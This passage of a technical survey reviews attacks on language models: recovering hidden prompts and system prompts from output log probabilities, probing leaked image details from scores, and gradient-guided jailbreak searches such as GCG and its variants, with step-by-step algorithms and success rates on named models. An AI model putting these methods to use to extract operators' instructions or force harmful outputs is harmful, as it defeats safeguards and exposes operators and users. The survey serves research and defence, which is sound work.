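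On prompts held out from training, the inverter reproduced 27% exactly for the base version of Llama 2 and 23% for the chat version. Partial recovery was much more common. Token F1, which measures the overlap between the tokens of the real prompt and those of the guess, was 78 out of 100 for the base version and 76 for the chat version. Another inverter, trained on text sampled from the chat model, had a token F1 of 65 and got no prompt exactly right.

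Asking the model for its prompt sometimes worked better than using the inverter. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 36.5% of the prompts exactly from the base model, which tends to repeat its input. The same approach recovered none from the chat model. The inverter therefore has the advantage on models that developers have trained not to repeat their instructions.

Inverters also need a lot of training data. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, retrained this one with 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets, and it recovered only 0.05% of prompts exactly. They were promoting a rival method and didn't limit prompt length, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 23%. Still, an attacker who had to buy millions of complete distributions through an API would pay a lot before recovering any prompts.

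### Using several generation steps

Some parts of a prompt may be recoverable only after the model has written part of its reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the next-token distributions from many generation steps. Its method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), first compresses each distribution to a much smaller size without losing information.

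The five-token model shows how the compression works. For prompt 1, the log probabilities of A, B and E are −3.44, −2.44 and −0.44. Subtracting E's value from the other two leaves −3 and −2. These equal the differences between the logits, so they are fixed linear functions of the hidden state. The first is −h₁ − h₂ and the second is −2h₁, which gives h = (1, 2). Since h determines all five log probabilities, these three contain the same information as the full list.

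As in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment, D + 1 log probabilities are enough for a model with hidden dimension D. An attacker who doesn't know W can't solve for h, but the inverter can still learn to use its input during training, because that input is always h multiplied by the same unknown matrix. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens have nearly identical rows in W and add little information.

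PILS would need an estimated 4,600 log probabilities per step from gpt-3.5-turbo instead of 100,277, so it could use 21 steps and still need fewer than the older method does for one. The inverter is again T5-base, which now receives one compressed vector per step.

They tested it on three sets of prompts. One was held out from the 2 million training prompts. The other two came from different sources: Alpaca Code, which contains programming requests, and Anthropic HH, which contains prompts from a dataset on helpful and harmless behavior. For Llama 2 Chat, the shares of prompts recovered exactly were:

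| Method | Held-out prompts | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt, text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, trained and tested on 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The rise from 17% to 60% that Nazir and colleagues highlight is in the Alpaca Code column. The 17% is the score of output2prompt, an earlier inverter that uses only the model's text. The best earlier method based on log probabilities scored 8.2%.

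Much of that gain came from letting the model write for longer. With the same trained inverter, going from 16 steps to 32 more than doubled exact recovery on Alpaca Code. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to the way chat models usually paraphrase a request as they answer it, so evidence about the later parts of a prompt may not appear until well into the reply. In one example, the inverter became confident that the prompt contained "afraid" when the model's output reached the word "fear", a clue present in both the scores and the text at that step.

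Results were weaker in other settings. Using 32 steps, PILS recovered 32.6%, 21.6% and 5.1% of prompts from Llama 3 Instruct on the three test sets. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the model's more thorough safety training makes it harder to invert. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat also transferred poorly to Mistral 7B Instruct, where its token F1 on the held-out prompts was 38, compared with 61 for output2prompt. An attacker would therefore do best to train a separate inverter for each target model.

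System prompts, which hold the operator's hidden instructions and are the most obvious target for an attacker, were much harder to recover. PILS reached a token F1 of 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, and 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each. At that level, an attacker learns many of the words but can't rely on the exact wording.

### Details that the answer leaves out

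Hidden states also contain information about parts of the input that have nothing to do with the question. In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information reaches the output scores. They used three models that accept images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They asked each model whether an image contained a certain object and told it to reply in one word. The answer conveys a single bit, so any other information recovered from the scores is a leak.

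The images came from two datasets. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, each with a known shape, size, color and material. MSCOCO contains ordinary photographs with labels for the things in them. The researchers also made copies of the images with blur or random noise added.

Linear probes were trained on the logits for the first token of each answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of its inputs. If it succeeds on new images, the scores contain information about the property in an easily readable form. All versions of the same image were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the probes couldn't succeed by remembering images.

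To imitate an API that returns the top 20 scores, the researchers hid all the others and filled each gap with the lowest visible value. They compared this with the top two scores, which were those for "yes" and "no", with sets of several hundred scores, and with the hidden states themselves. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Property predicted | Guessing | Top 2 | Top 20 | Several hundred | Best hidden state |
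|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the object asked about (accuracy) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Size of the object asked about (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Person in a photograph, not asked about (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The first three rows come from CLEVR and the last from MSCOCO. The other two models showed the same pattern.

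The top two scores revealed very little. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that these scores predict the amount of image noise with high accuracy, but their CLEVR results don't support this. The average squared error was about 0.77 for all three models, compared with 1.00 for guessing.

The probes did almost as well with several hundred scores as with the hidden states. Because of the geometry of the output layer, once the number of scores reaches the hidden dimension, a linear probe can normally compute from them anything it could compute from the last hidden state. Far fewer scores were enough in the experiment, where 30 to 40 already gave an accuracy of 0.84 for color.

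These larger sets give the probe more information than an ordinary top-k reply would, though. The researchers chose a fixed list of tokens, those whose logits rose highest anywhere in the training data, and gave the probe all their values every time. To get the same values, an attacker would need an API that returns scores for tokens of the attacker's choice. A real top-20 reply contains a different set of tokens each time, which explains why 20 scores did so much worse than 30 or 40.

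The top-20 results are the ones that apply to most commercial APIs. They reveal a good deal about the object in the question, including properties the question didn't mention, although the probes did better on properties it did mention. They reveal much less about the rest of the image. Accuracy for the presence of a person was 0.58, only slightly better than a coin toss. The study used logits, whereas APIs tend to return log probabilities, which lack the logits' additive constant.

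The researchers also compared the final scores with a signal that requires white-box access. The tuned lens translates the hidden state at every layer into logits, which show how the relative scores of "yes" and "no" change from layer to layer. With the same number of values from each source, the final scores better predicted the color of the object in the question (for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.85 versus 0.62). The layer-by-layer values were slightly better for counting the other objects (average error 1.13 versus 1.27). For these predictions, access to the model's internals added little to a moderately long list of output scores.

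Training a probe takes few queries compared with prompt inversion. On two CLEVR tasks, performance was better than chance at 100 queries, even with only the top 20 scores, and began to level off at around 5,000. However, the attacker needs labeled images similar to the victim's, and the study trained and tested its probes on the same kinds of images with the same form of question.

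## What an input gradient measures and how accurate it is

An attacker who has the weights can run a backward pass to estimate how changes to the prompt would affect the target loss. The gradient is exact for very small changes but much less reliable for predicting the effect of replacing a whole token.

### One entry for every token

The backward pass computes g_i, the gradient of the target loss with respect to the embedding at position i of the prompt. A target of several tokens still needs only one backward pass, because the target loss is a single sum over those tokens.

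Since the embedding is the embedding matrix times the one-hot vector, raising the one-hot entry for a token v by a small amount δ adds δ times v's embedding, e_v, to the embedding at that position. By the chain rule, the loss changes by δ times the dot product of e_v and g_i. The entry for v in the input gradient is therefore:

∂L/∂x_{i,v} = e_v · g_i

Suppose the toy model's embeddings are (1, 0) for *yes*, (0, 1) for *no* and (−1, 1) for *maybe*. The prompt is "no maybe", and the backward pass gives a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2) at the first position. The entries at that position are −0.3 for *yes*, 0.2 for *no* and 0.5 for *maybe*.

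Each entry describes the effect of adding a little of a token to what is already there. A token swap also removes the current token, so its estimated effect is the difference between two entries:

ΔL ≈ (e_v − e_current) · g_i

Replacing *no* with *yes* should change the loss by −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, and replacing it with *maybe* should change it by 0.3. If the model adds a position vector to each embedding, that vector is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels when we subtract one embedding from the other.

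Subtracting the current token's entry shifts every estimate at a position by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of tokens there, but it does affect comparisons between positions. Suppose the gradient at the second position, which holds *maybe*, is (0.2, −0.4). The entry for *no* is −0.4, lower than the −0.3 for *yes* at the first position. But the entry for *maybe* is −0.6, so replacing *maybe* with *no* should raise the loss by 0.2. The swap to *yes* at the first position is therefore better, although its raw entry is higher.

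The one-hot gradient and the embedding gradient give the same ranking at any position, because the formula above turns one into the other. Some papers still treat them as different tools. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding tokens that make models malfunction, classifies earlier search methods partly by which of the two they use.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced this estimate in *HotFlip* (2017), which attacked a program that sorts news items into four topics. The program read its text one character at a time, so the swaps replaced characters. *HotFlip* represents a swap from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in a's place, 1 in b's place and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss along that vector is the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a, which is the difference given above. To make the program get the topic wrong,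 *HotFlip* looked for the swap that would most increase the loss on the correct topic, whereas a prompt search looks for the one that would most decrease the loss on a chosen target.

In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the program classified an item about a township's centenary as world news with 57% confidence. After they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, it classified the item as science and technology with 95% confidence. Attacks often needed several changes, and on average the researchers had to change 4.18% of an item's characters to get a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence.

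The estimate works for any loss that is differentiable with respect to the embeddings. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to discourage people from training a new model on another model's written reasoning. The loss is the new model's test loss after training on the text. The method makes the token swap estimated to increase that loss the most, then repeats this for further tokens.

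### What one backward pass saves

For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, the input gradient has 640,000 entries, one for each possible token at each position. Finding the exact effect of each token swap takes a separate forward pass. Estimating the effects of all the swaps takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the 20 embedding gradients by the embedding matrix. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, that last step takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, fewer than a model with 7 billion parameters needs to process one token.

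In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed a search that computes one gradient per step and then tests 512 swaps exactly. Each step took 9.2 seconds with Llama 2 7B Chat on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, testing all 640,000 swaps would take more than three hours to change one token. Zhao and colleagues found that the 512 exact tests, not the gradient, take the most computation in each step.

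This shortcut applies to single swaps. The same prompt has about 195 billion possible pairs of swaps at two different positions, and the first-order estimate for a pair is the sum of the two separate estimates. Two swaps estimated at −0.4 each get a combined estimate of −0.8, whether they reinforce each other or cancel out. Ebrahimi and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the gradient after each change. Their attack kept several partly changed versions of the text and added up the estimates for the changes that led to each one. For b versions and r changes, it took on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

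They also used a version of the attack that made all its changes after a single backward pass. This made it fast enough to generate altered texts during training for the classifier to learn from. This training reduced the full attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to the full attack being stronger than the faster version used in training.

### Why an API user can't measure the slope

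Someone who can't run a backward pass can still estimate a gradient using only forward passes. They add 0.001 to one number in an embedding, run the model again and divide the change in the loss by 0.001. Repeating this for every number in 20 positions, with 4,096 numbers each, takes 81,920 forward passes on top of the original one. This is slow, but it works with any software that accepts embeddings as input.

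A typical text API accepts only text or token numbers, and the provider's software looks up the embeddings. In the toy example, a user can change the first embedding from (0, 1) to (1, 0) or (−1, 1) by choosing a different word, but no word gives (0.001, 1). If the API returns scores for the target, each query therefore measures the full effect of one swap, which is more useful than an estimate for that swap. However, it doesn't reveal the slope at the starting point, which would provide estimates for all the swaps the user hasn't tried.

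Combining many queries doesn't generally recover the exact gradient. A user who knew all the embeddings could test 4,096 different swaps at one position and solve for the gradient that best fits the results. This would equal the true gradient only if the loss changed linearly from the current token to each replacement. Otherwise, it would be a kind of average slope over long distances. The method also takes 4,096 queries for one position and requires the model's embeddings, which most providers don't publish.

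### When the straight line is wrong

The first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one token to the other. A made-up loss with two-number embeddings shows what can go wrong. For an embedding x = (x₁, x₂), let the loss be:

L = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5|x|²

The last term is 1.5 times the squared distance from the origin. The current token is at the origin, where the loss is zero and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). There are two candidates to replace it:

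| Candidate | Distance | Predicted change | Curvature term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | 0.45 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The gradient ranks the first candidate well ahead of the second, but the first raises the loss and the second lowers it. The gradient's direction is correct, since moving from the origin towards the first candidate, (1, 0), lowers the loss for the first third of the way, to about −0.17. The loss then rises, returning to zero two thirds of the way along and reaching 0.5 at the candidate. Stopping a third of the way along would give a lower loss than either candidate, but no token has that embedding.

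Curvature can also make a good swap look bad. If the last term were −1.5|x|², a token at (−1, 0) would have a predicted change of +1 and a true change of −0.5. A search that tested only swaps with negative estimates would skip this token.

The error from curvature generally grows with the square of the distance, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to the distance. Among tokens in the same direction from the current one, the most distant always gets the largest predicted improvement, even though its estimate is the least reliable. The ranking is therefore biased toward tokens whose improvement the gradient overstates.

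First-order estimates can be accurate for changes gentler than a token swap. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the vector for one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured how much less likely the model became to give its answer. The test used eight written solutions to school mathematics problems and counted only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction. Shrinking a vector keeps its direction, and the change passed only through the layers above. A token swap puts a different vector at the input, so the change passes through every layer.

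### Measurements on real models

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well the gradient ranks token swaps for a target loss like the one in this report. They were trying to improve GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search by Zou and colleagues that uses the gradient to pick candidates and then computes their actual loss. They let the search change only one token. Every ten steps over a 100-step run, they ranked the 64 tokens with the best gradient entries both by gradient and by actual loss, which gave 640 pairs of ranks.

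The agreement between the rankings was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even with 640 independent pairs, chance alone would often produce a value that size. These pairs came from only ten moments in the search, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

The agreement score is weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems, because the comparison included only the gradient's own top 64 tokens. Height may be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, since nearly all of them are tall, but it still matters in basketball. Likewise, the gradient's ranking can be useless within the top 64 even if those 64 tokens are far better than tokens picked at random. Li and colleagues' agreement score does not measure whether they are better.

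They then added a penalty to each gradient entry, equal to a constant λ times the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. In the made-up example with λ = 2, the score for (1, 0) becomes −1 + 2 = 1.0, and the score for (0.2, −0.4) becomes −0.4 + 0.89 = 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the penalty correctly ranks the useful swap first. The scores no longer predict the change in loss, since the useful swap now has a positive score.

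With λ = 10, the agreement rose to 0.285. That is a large improvement, but distance and gradient together still leave most of the variation in the true ranking unexplained. The penalty also lowered the average final loss of the search. In tests on Llama 2 7B with 20 changeable tokens, that loss was 0.347 without the penalty, 0.317 with λ = 3, 0.268 with λ = 10 and 0.307 with λ = 30. If the penalty is too large, the search chooses tokens mainly because they are close, regardless of their gradients.

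Another of their experiments indirectly supports the low agreement figure. If the order within the shortlist is informative, testing mostly the highest-ranked tokens should work better than testing the shortlist evenly. With the plain gradient ranking, favoring the top tokens and skipping prompts already tested lowered the final loss only from 0.350 to 0.347. With the distance penalty, favoring the top tokens lowered it from 0.309 to 0.268.

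Wu and colleagues set a stricter distance limit, considering only the 32 tokens closest to the current one. They were looking for glitch tokens, which a model can't repeat correctly when asked, and used the gradient to estimate how uncertain each token would make the model. The search found fewer glitch tokens without the distance limit, and generally also with a larger neighborhood. They attribute this to the estimate becoming less accurate further from the current token. But earlier work they cite found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so searching nearby might help even if the estimates were no more accurate there. They counted the glitch tokens they found but didn't compare the estimated uncertainty with the true values, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

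Staying close also reduces the number of available swaps. In a version of HotFlip for whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, meaning they pointed in similar directions. They also required the same part of speech and excluded very common words. These rules were meant to preserve the meaning of film reviews, but they left only 41 successful attacks, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had originally got right. A prompt search doesn't usually need to preserve meaning, so it can use looser limits.

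ARCA, the search algorithm in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), instead averages first-order estimates taken at several randomly chosen tokens, so the ranking doesn't depend on the gradient at just one token.

### Better results in document retrieval

The gradient did considerably better in a study of search engines. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked dense retrievers, which convert queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors best match the query. The attacker changes the tokens of a passage until it matches as many queries as possible, then adds the passage to the collection. The loss is the negative of the average match between the passage and a set of queries.

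Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking. The gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. A random ranking would put the best swap in the top ten about 0.03% of the time if the comparison covered a full vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, and still only about 7% of the time if it covered 150 candidates, the number their attack tests at each step.

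This gradient is good for drawing up a short list of swaps but poor for picking a single one, because its top choice is wrong 91% of the time. The result may not apply to chatbots. A retriever's score is a dot product between two vectors, and the loss averages that score over many queries, which could make the loss smoother than the probability of a particular string. The study also measured where the single best token ranked, whereas Li and colleagues compared the order of 64 tokens that were already shortlisted, so the two results are hard to compare directly, although the retriever's gradient looks more informative.

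### Small gains and large gains

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) examined which swaps help. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature responds to something in the text, such as a particular word or subject. The goal was to find prompts that activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible, so the loss was the negative of that feature's activation.

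For each of 50 features, one study revisited the prompts visited during the best and worst of several earlier searches. It tried 64 new swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded the gradient rank of every swap that improved the prompt. The improvements were spread almost evenly across those 1,024 ranks, so a better rank made a swap only slightly more likely to help.

When Cardoso and colleagues added up the gains in each range of ranks, the top ranks had a disproportionate share. A highly ranked swap was not much more likely to help than a lower-ranked one, but it was more likely to help a lot. This matters for a search that tests many swaps and keeps only the best, because it benefits from occasional large gains and discards the many small ones.

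They also tried tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary instead of from the gradient's shortlist, and more of the improvements came from tokens that the gradient ranked highly. This supports interpreting the 0.044 figure to mean that the gradient can separate better from worse tokens over the whole vocabulary even when it barely predicts their order within a shortlist. However, the evidence comes from different models and losses, so the match is suggestive at best.

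A third set of candidates came from the model's own predictions for the token at that position. Many of the improvements in this set were near the top of the gradient's ranking, but another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient consistently undervalues certain tokens, as in the example above with negative curvature. But they counted improvements, not the proportion of candidates that helped, so part of the cluster could have appeared just because the model proposed a lot of punctuation.

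These features may be an especially hard case. Cardoso and colleagues compare finding some of them to finding a needle in a haystack, because a feature may respond to only one token in the vocabulary. The gradient at an unrelated token may then be little help in finding that one. The gradient might be more useful for the target loss, because that loss depends on the probabilities of several tokens, which many different prompts could raise. None of these studies compared the two kinds of loss on the same model.

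### What a rough ranking is worth

Zhao and colleagues say that the gradient is not an accurate estimate of the loss after a swap, so a search has to check each candidate with a forward pass. With that check in place, the gradient only has to produce a shortlist with enough good swaps in it, not identify the best one.

Even a rough ranking can make a search much more likely to find an improvement. Suppose one in every thousand possible swaps lowers the loss, but one in every hundred on the gradient's shortlist does. Testing 512 random swaps would then find at least one improvement about 40% of the time, while testing 512 from the shortlist would find one more than 99% of the time, even if the order within the shortlist were random. These proportions are invented, and real ones change during a search because improvements become rarer as the prompt gets better.

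This also means that an approximate gradient might be good enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient, computed from one of the model's intermediate layers. It then tests the candidates with exact forward passes, as the ordinary search does. Prediction errors can waste tests or leave good swaps off the shortlist, but they can't make a harmful swap look like an improvement once the search has measured its true loss.

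## Gradient-guided token search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) shortlists token swaps using a rough gradient ranking, then uses forward passes to choose among them. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023, and many later attacks on open-weight models are variants of it.

### One step of GCG

GCG starts with a prompt in which it may change certain positions, typically 20 tokens placed after the user's request. It then repeats four operations:

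1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the input gradient.
2. At each changeable position, list the k tokens with the lowest gradient entries.
3. Draw B swaps at random from these lists, each of which changes one position.
4. Run the model forward on each of the B changed prompts, compute the target loss, and continue from the prompt with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues listed k = 256 candidate tokens for each position, tested B = 512 swaps per step and ran 500 steps. With 20 positions, the lists hold 5,120 swaps, so each step tests at most a tenth of them. A full run takes 500 backward passes and tests 256,000 changed prompts.

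Suppose the target is "Good morning" and the changeable part of the prompt is "table green seven", which gives a target loss of 6.2. With B = 4, the random draw might produce these swaps (the numbers are invented):

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| *table* to *river* | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| *seven* to *coffee* | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| *table* to *sunrise* | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| *green* to *early* | 5.7 | 6.1 |

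GCG continues from "sunrise green seven", which raises the probability of the target from 0.20% to 0.33%. The next step needs a new gradient because the old one was computed for the old prompt. The swap to *river* had the best estimate of the four but made the prompt worse. GCG therefore needs the gradient to choose which swaps to test and the measured loss to choose which one to keep.

The published GCG algorithm compares the changed prompts only with each other, not with the current prompt. If all four swaps had raised the loss, GCG would still have made the one that raised it least. The loss can therefore go up during a run, so an implementation has to store the best prompt found so far.

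The same loop can search for one string of tokens that works on many requests by summing their gradients and losses. Zou and colleagues began with a single request and added another each time the string worked on all the earlier ones. A string optimized on 25 requests for Llama 2 7B Chat also worked on 84% of 100 other requests. They also summed gradients and losses over several models to make prompts that transfer to models they couldn't inspect.

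### AutoPrompt and the choice of position

GCG is a small modification of *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a method for finding out what language models already know without training them further. In one experiment, the researchers added the same few tokens to every film review and had the model fill in a blank at the end. They searched for the tokens that made the right kind of word, positive or negative, most likely across the training reviews.

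AutoPrompt found a prompt for RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, that classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The prompt it found consisted of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to try.

At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position, ranks the vocabulary for that position by gradient, and tests the top k tokens with forward passes. Shin and colleagues computed the gradient on one batch of reviews and tested the candidates on another, so a token couldn't be chosen just because it worked on the reviews used to compute the gradient.

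GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once, while AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step. In the "Good morning" example, if AutoPrompt had picked the second position, it would have tested only replacements for *green* and could not have found *sunrise* in that step, however many forward passes it used.

### Why rounding can ruin a prompt

GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) adjust continuous values instead of requiring every position to hold a real token, so they can follow the gradient in small steps, as training does. GBDA learns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position, feeds the model a noisy blend of token embeddings, and samples tokens from the distributions at the end. PEZ adjusts the embeddings themselves, but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens.

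Both methods must eventually turn their continuous solution into text. Suppose a position has only two possible tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers −1 and 1, and the loss is 4x². The relaxed search finds an equal blend of the two at x = 0, where the loss is zero and the target has probability 1, but no prompt can reproduce that blend. Rounding to either token raises the loss to 4, which lowers the target's probability to less than 2%.

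The search has many more ways to fail like this on a real model. With 20 positions and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a relaxed prompt has 81,920 adjustable numbers. The model was never trained on blends of token embeddings, so a low loss at a blend is weak evidence of a low loss at the tokens nearby. Rounding also changes all 20 positions at once, and a blend at one position may have worked only in combination with the exact blends at the others.

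PEZ computes gradients at real tokens, so it doesn't rely on the loss at a blend of tokens. But many small updates may leave the rounded prompt unchanged, and a later one may switch several tokens at once, with no test of whether they work together. GCG avoids both problems by changing one token at a time and measuring the result.

### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues tested all four methods on exact strings. They took 100 harmful strings and searched for a 20-token prompt that would make the model output each one word for word. The targets came from a set with an average length of 16 tokens. The open chatbot Vicuna-7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave these results:

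| Method | Vicuna-7B: exact strings | Vicuna-7B: final loss | Llama 2 7B: exact strings | Llama 2 7B: final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

One wrong token counts as a failure, which helps explain why a modest difference in loss between GCG and AutoPrompt led to a large difference in success rate. On an easier task, where any real attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as a success, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests with Vicuna-7B and GCG on 99%.

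The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. Both methods used a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512 tests. AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, which allows at most 256 different swaps, so it could not have filled its batch without repeats.

These results are for models from 2023, and the zeros for PEZ and GBDA do not mean that continuous methods always fail. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested GBDA against six models on the easier task, and GBDA's success rate ranged from 0% on Llama 2 13B to 70% on Mistral 7B.

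In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tested another relaxation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Their version rounds the prompt at every step, measures the true loss of the rounded prompt and keeps the best one. With the usual opening phrase as the target, PGD succeeded on 57% of requests with Llama 3 8B, compared with 35% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B it did worse, at 17% against 32%, and on three other models the two were within nine points. The results show that a relaxation can work if the search keeps checking real prompts. They don't show that PGD is the better method, because it had 50 changeable tokens and 5,000 steps, while GCG had 20 tokens and 500 steps.

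### Better shortlists

Much of the later work aims to improve the swaps on GCG's shortlist. In Faster-GCG, Li and colleagues combined the distance penalty from the previous section with a random draw that favors top-ranked swaps and a record of prompts already tested.

Faster-GCG needs the record because a search that concentrates on the top-ranked swaps can easily return to the same ones, whereas plain GCG retests old prompts only about 6% of the time. On Llama 2 7B, Faster-GCG had a success rate of 42.2% without the record and 66.0% with it, compared with 58.2% for plain GCG.

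Li and colleagues compared the methods on five models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen3.5-4B (released in February 2026). With 64 tests per step, the average success rate was 65.8% for GCG and 69.5% for Faster-GCG. The gain was largest on Llama 2 7B and less than one point on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Li and colleagues highlight a success rate of 78.1%, but that result is for a variant with twice as many changeable tokens, placed before the request instead of after it.

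Faster-GCG improves on GCG more in computation than in success rate. On Llama 2 7B, Faster-GCG with 64 tests per step did about as well as GCG with 512, and took 7 minutes instead of 49. When both used 512, the difference in success rate shrank to 1.7 points. Better ranking therefore helps most when the attacker can run only a few tests, which fits the idea that extra forward passes can make up for a poor shortlist.

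Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, rank by direction first. They object that GCG's estimate multiplies how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction by how far it moves, so a long step in a poor direction can outrank a shorter step in a good one. Their method first keeps the k tokens with the highest cosine similarity between the swap and the downhill direction:

cos = −g · (e_v − e_current) / (|g| |e_v − e_current|)

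It then draws from those tokens at random, favoring the ones with the largest estimated improvement. The made-up loss from the previous section, −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5|x|², shows what this achieves. The current token is again at the origin, and there is now a third candidate at (3, 3):

| Candidate | Estimated change | Cosine | Score with distance penalty (λ = 2) | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −1.5 | 0.32 | 7.0 | +25.5 |
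| (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | −0.4 | 0.80 | 0.49 | −0.1 |

GCG gives the top rank to a swap that sharply raises the loss. With k = 2, the direction-first method drops that swap but then ranks (1, 0) highest, which still raises the loss. Dividing by distance only removes the advantage of a long step. The distance penalty also counts the step's length against it, and ranks the useful swap first.

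On Llama 2 7B Chat, the direction-first ranking alone raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. All the rates in that experiment are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test requests, so the gain may be two requests. Success reached 100% only after Xu and colleagues also changed the loss. The new loss penalizes refusals that follow the target opening and, once the model writes the opening, harmless continuations. In the same step, they removed an extra phrase that earlier work had added to the target, so the new loss may not account for the whole increase.

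In the main comparison, TAO-Attack and I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG, both succeeded on every request with Llama 2 7B Chat and two other models. Those searches started from a string that the researchers had optimized on an easier request. In a stricter test without that starting string, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama 2 7B Chat and I-GCG on 68%. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 100% and 80%. On Qwen2.5 7B, both methods reached 100%, but TAO-Attack averaged 21 steps and I-GCG 66.

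Li and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they retested TAO-Attack on their five models. It averaged 66.7%, less than one percentage point above plain GCG, although it beat Faster-GCG on two models. They were promoting a rival method and used smaller batches and a graded measure of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the large gains Xu and colleagues report seem to depend on the setup.

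### Where to put the tokens

GCG normally adds its tokens after the request, mostly by convention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran it on 100 requests with the tokens before the request, and again with the tokens after it:

| Model | Success with tokens before | Success with tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
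| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is better in general, but the choice matters a great deal for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Eddoubi and colleagues also moved the finished tokens to the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either placement worked. This raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99% for tokens optimized for placement before the request, though part of that rise comes from having a second try.

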